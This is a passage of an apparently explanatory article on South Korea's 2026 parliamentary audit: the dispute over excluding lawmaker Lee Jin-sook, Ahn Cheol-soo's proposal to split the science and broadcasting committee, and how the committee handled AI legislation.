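Lee's party, the People Power Party, also complained of unequal treatment. Kim Hyun, a Democratic member, had been the regulator's vice chair and later served as the Democratic secretary on the committee without restriction. The comparison is fair as to past employment, but the Democratic case against Lee rested on particular decisions and lawsuits, and her party would need to show that Kim had similar ones. The same day, the People Power Party asked the Constitutional Court to rule on the exclusion. It called the vote an unprecedented attack on a lawmaker's constitutional power to audit the government, according to 변 (2026), in *“이진숙 방미통위 국감 참여 이해충돌”… 제척안 與 주도 가결 [2026 국정감사]*.

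### Ahn Cheol-soo's proposal to split the committee

The argument over Lee interrupted an audit session on recommendation algorithms, labels for AI-generated content and the protection of AI users, according to 최 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 김종철 “알고리즘 투명성 확보”…이진숙 제척 논란에 국감 한때 중단*. Two months earlier, Ahn Cheol-soo had told The Asia Business Daily (2026) that political fights over broadcasting had left the committee too little time for the AI industry, and that without them South Korea could have passed its AI law before the European Union. He wants one committee for science and technology and another for broadcasting and telecommunications, even if they have to share the present budget and staff. He also wants the Assembly to revise the AI Basic Act at least once a year.

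Ahn's example is about the previous Assembly. The European Union finished its law in May 2024, the same month that Assembly ended, so the delay he regrets came before Choi joined the committee. The new Assembly's committee moved faster, taking only two months to get from the first hearing to an approved text in a year when the parties were fighting bitterly over the broadcasting regulator. It seems the parties can pass a bill they both want despite their quarrels. Ahn's complaint is more convincing for routine oversight, where an interrupted session can leave questions unasked.

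A split might also lead two committees to compete for the same bill or each leave it to the other, because AI labels, false information and recommendation algorithms involve both technology and media.

Choi does not appear to have replied to Ahn in public. His work falls on both sides of the line that Ahn wants to draw. In his audit statement on GPUs and robots, he also called for changes to how public broadcasters are run and funded, and for a single law to cover all media. He pressed Google, Meta and X on how they deal with illegal content and organised deception, and asked for the same rules for foreign and Korean platforms. As secretary, he also has to defend his party's members when the majority tries to restrict them, and in autumn 2026 he spent part of the AI audit defending Lee Jin-sook.
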